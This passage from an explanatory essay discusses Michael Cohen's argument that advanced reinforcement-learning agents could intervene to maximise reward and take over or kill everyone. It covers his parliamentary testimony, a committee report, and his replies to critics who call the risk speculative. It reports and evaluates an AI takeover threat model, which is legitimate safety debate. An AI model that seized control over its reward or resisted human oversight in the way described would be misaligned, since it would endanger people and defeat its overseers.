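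Countries had regulated nuclear weapons fairly well for several decades, which gave her some hope. Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament* credits the nuclear comparison to Cohen, but the transcript shows that Osborne made it. Cohen had asked the committee to imagine a button on Mars that was labelled "geopolitical dominance" but actually killed everyone. He said countries would not race to press it if they all understood what it did. Gizmodo kept the "could" in its headline, perhaps because Cohen's sentence was short enough to quote whole.

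That summer the committee, by then renamed the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The report set out twelve challenges for policymakers, according to Cozier's *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI* (2023). It warned readers not to regard AI as capable of replacing humans "in all areas of society". Cohen had told the members to prepare for systems that do almost any task better than people, and had said there was a small chance they would arrive within five years. The committee also heard from other witnesses, so it is hard to say what Cohen and Osborne's evidence contributed.

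### The reply that it is speculation

In September 2024 Cohen told Kraus that academics were "very divided" about long-term planning agents, and that two socially acceptable remarks cut off a lot of thinking about them. One is "I'm not in the business of speculation". The other is that the speaker worries more about another problem, which they argue is serious without explaining why this one isn't. He thought these two remarks accounted for the vast majority of academic responses other than agreement.

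The 2022 article is a good answer to the remark about speculation. An academic can judge whether a conclusion follows from six assumptions without predicting anything, as an economist can study what a tax would do without forecasting whether a legislature will pass it. But the two-step version that Cohen gave Kraus begins with a forecast that advanced reinforcement learners will probably be very good at maximizing reward. This version is easier to remember but also easier to dismiss as speculation, because it leaves out the conditions that made the long version more than speculation.

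He heard the same remark from opponents of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, who called its talk of mass casualties speculative. He replied that investors such as Andreessen Horowitz had little to fear from the bill unless their companies might really cause such harm. He acknowledged that a company could also be penalized for an imminent harm that never happened. Investors might also have objected to the work of complying.

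The remark about other problems is more defensible than Cohen allows. A researcher who can work on only one problem needs to know which is worse or easier to solve, and can choose bias in hiring software without showing that AI takeover is harmless. The remark becomes an evasion when someone uses it as evidence against the takeover argument.

Cohen's estimate of how academics respond is an impression, and he offered no count. Some of his critics have given reasons. Turner's objection is to a premise that is not among the six listed assumptions, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a ban would hold even if the 2022 argument were valid.
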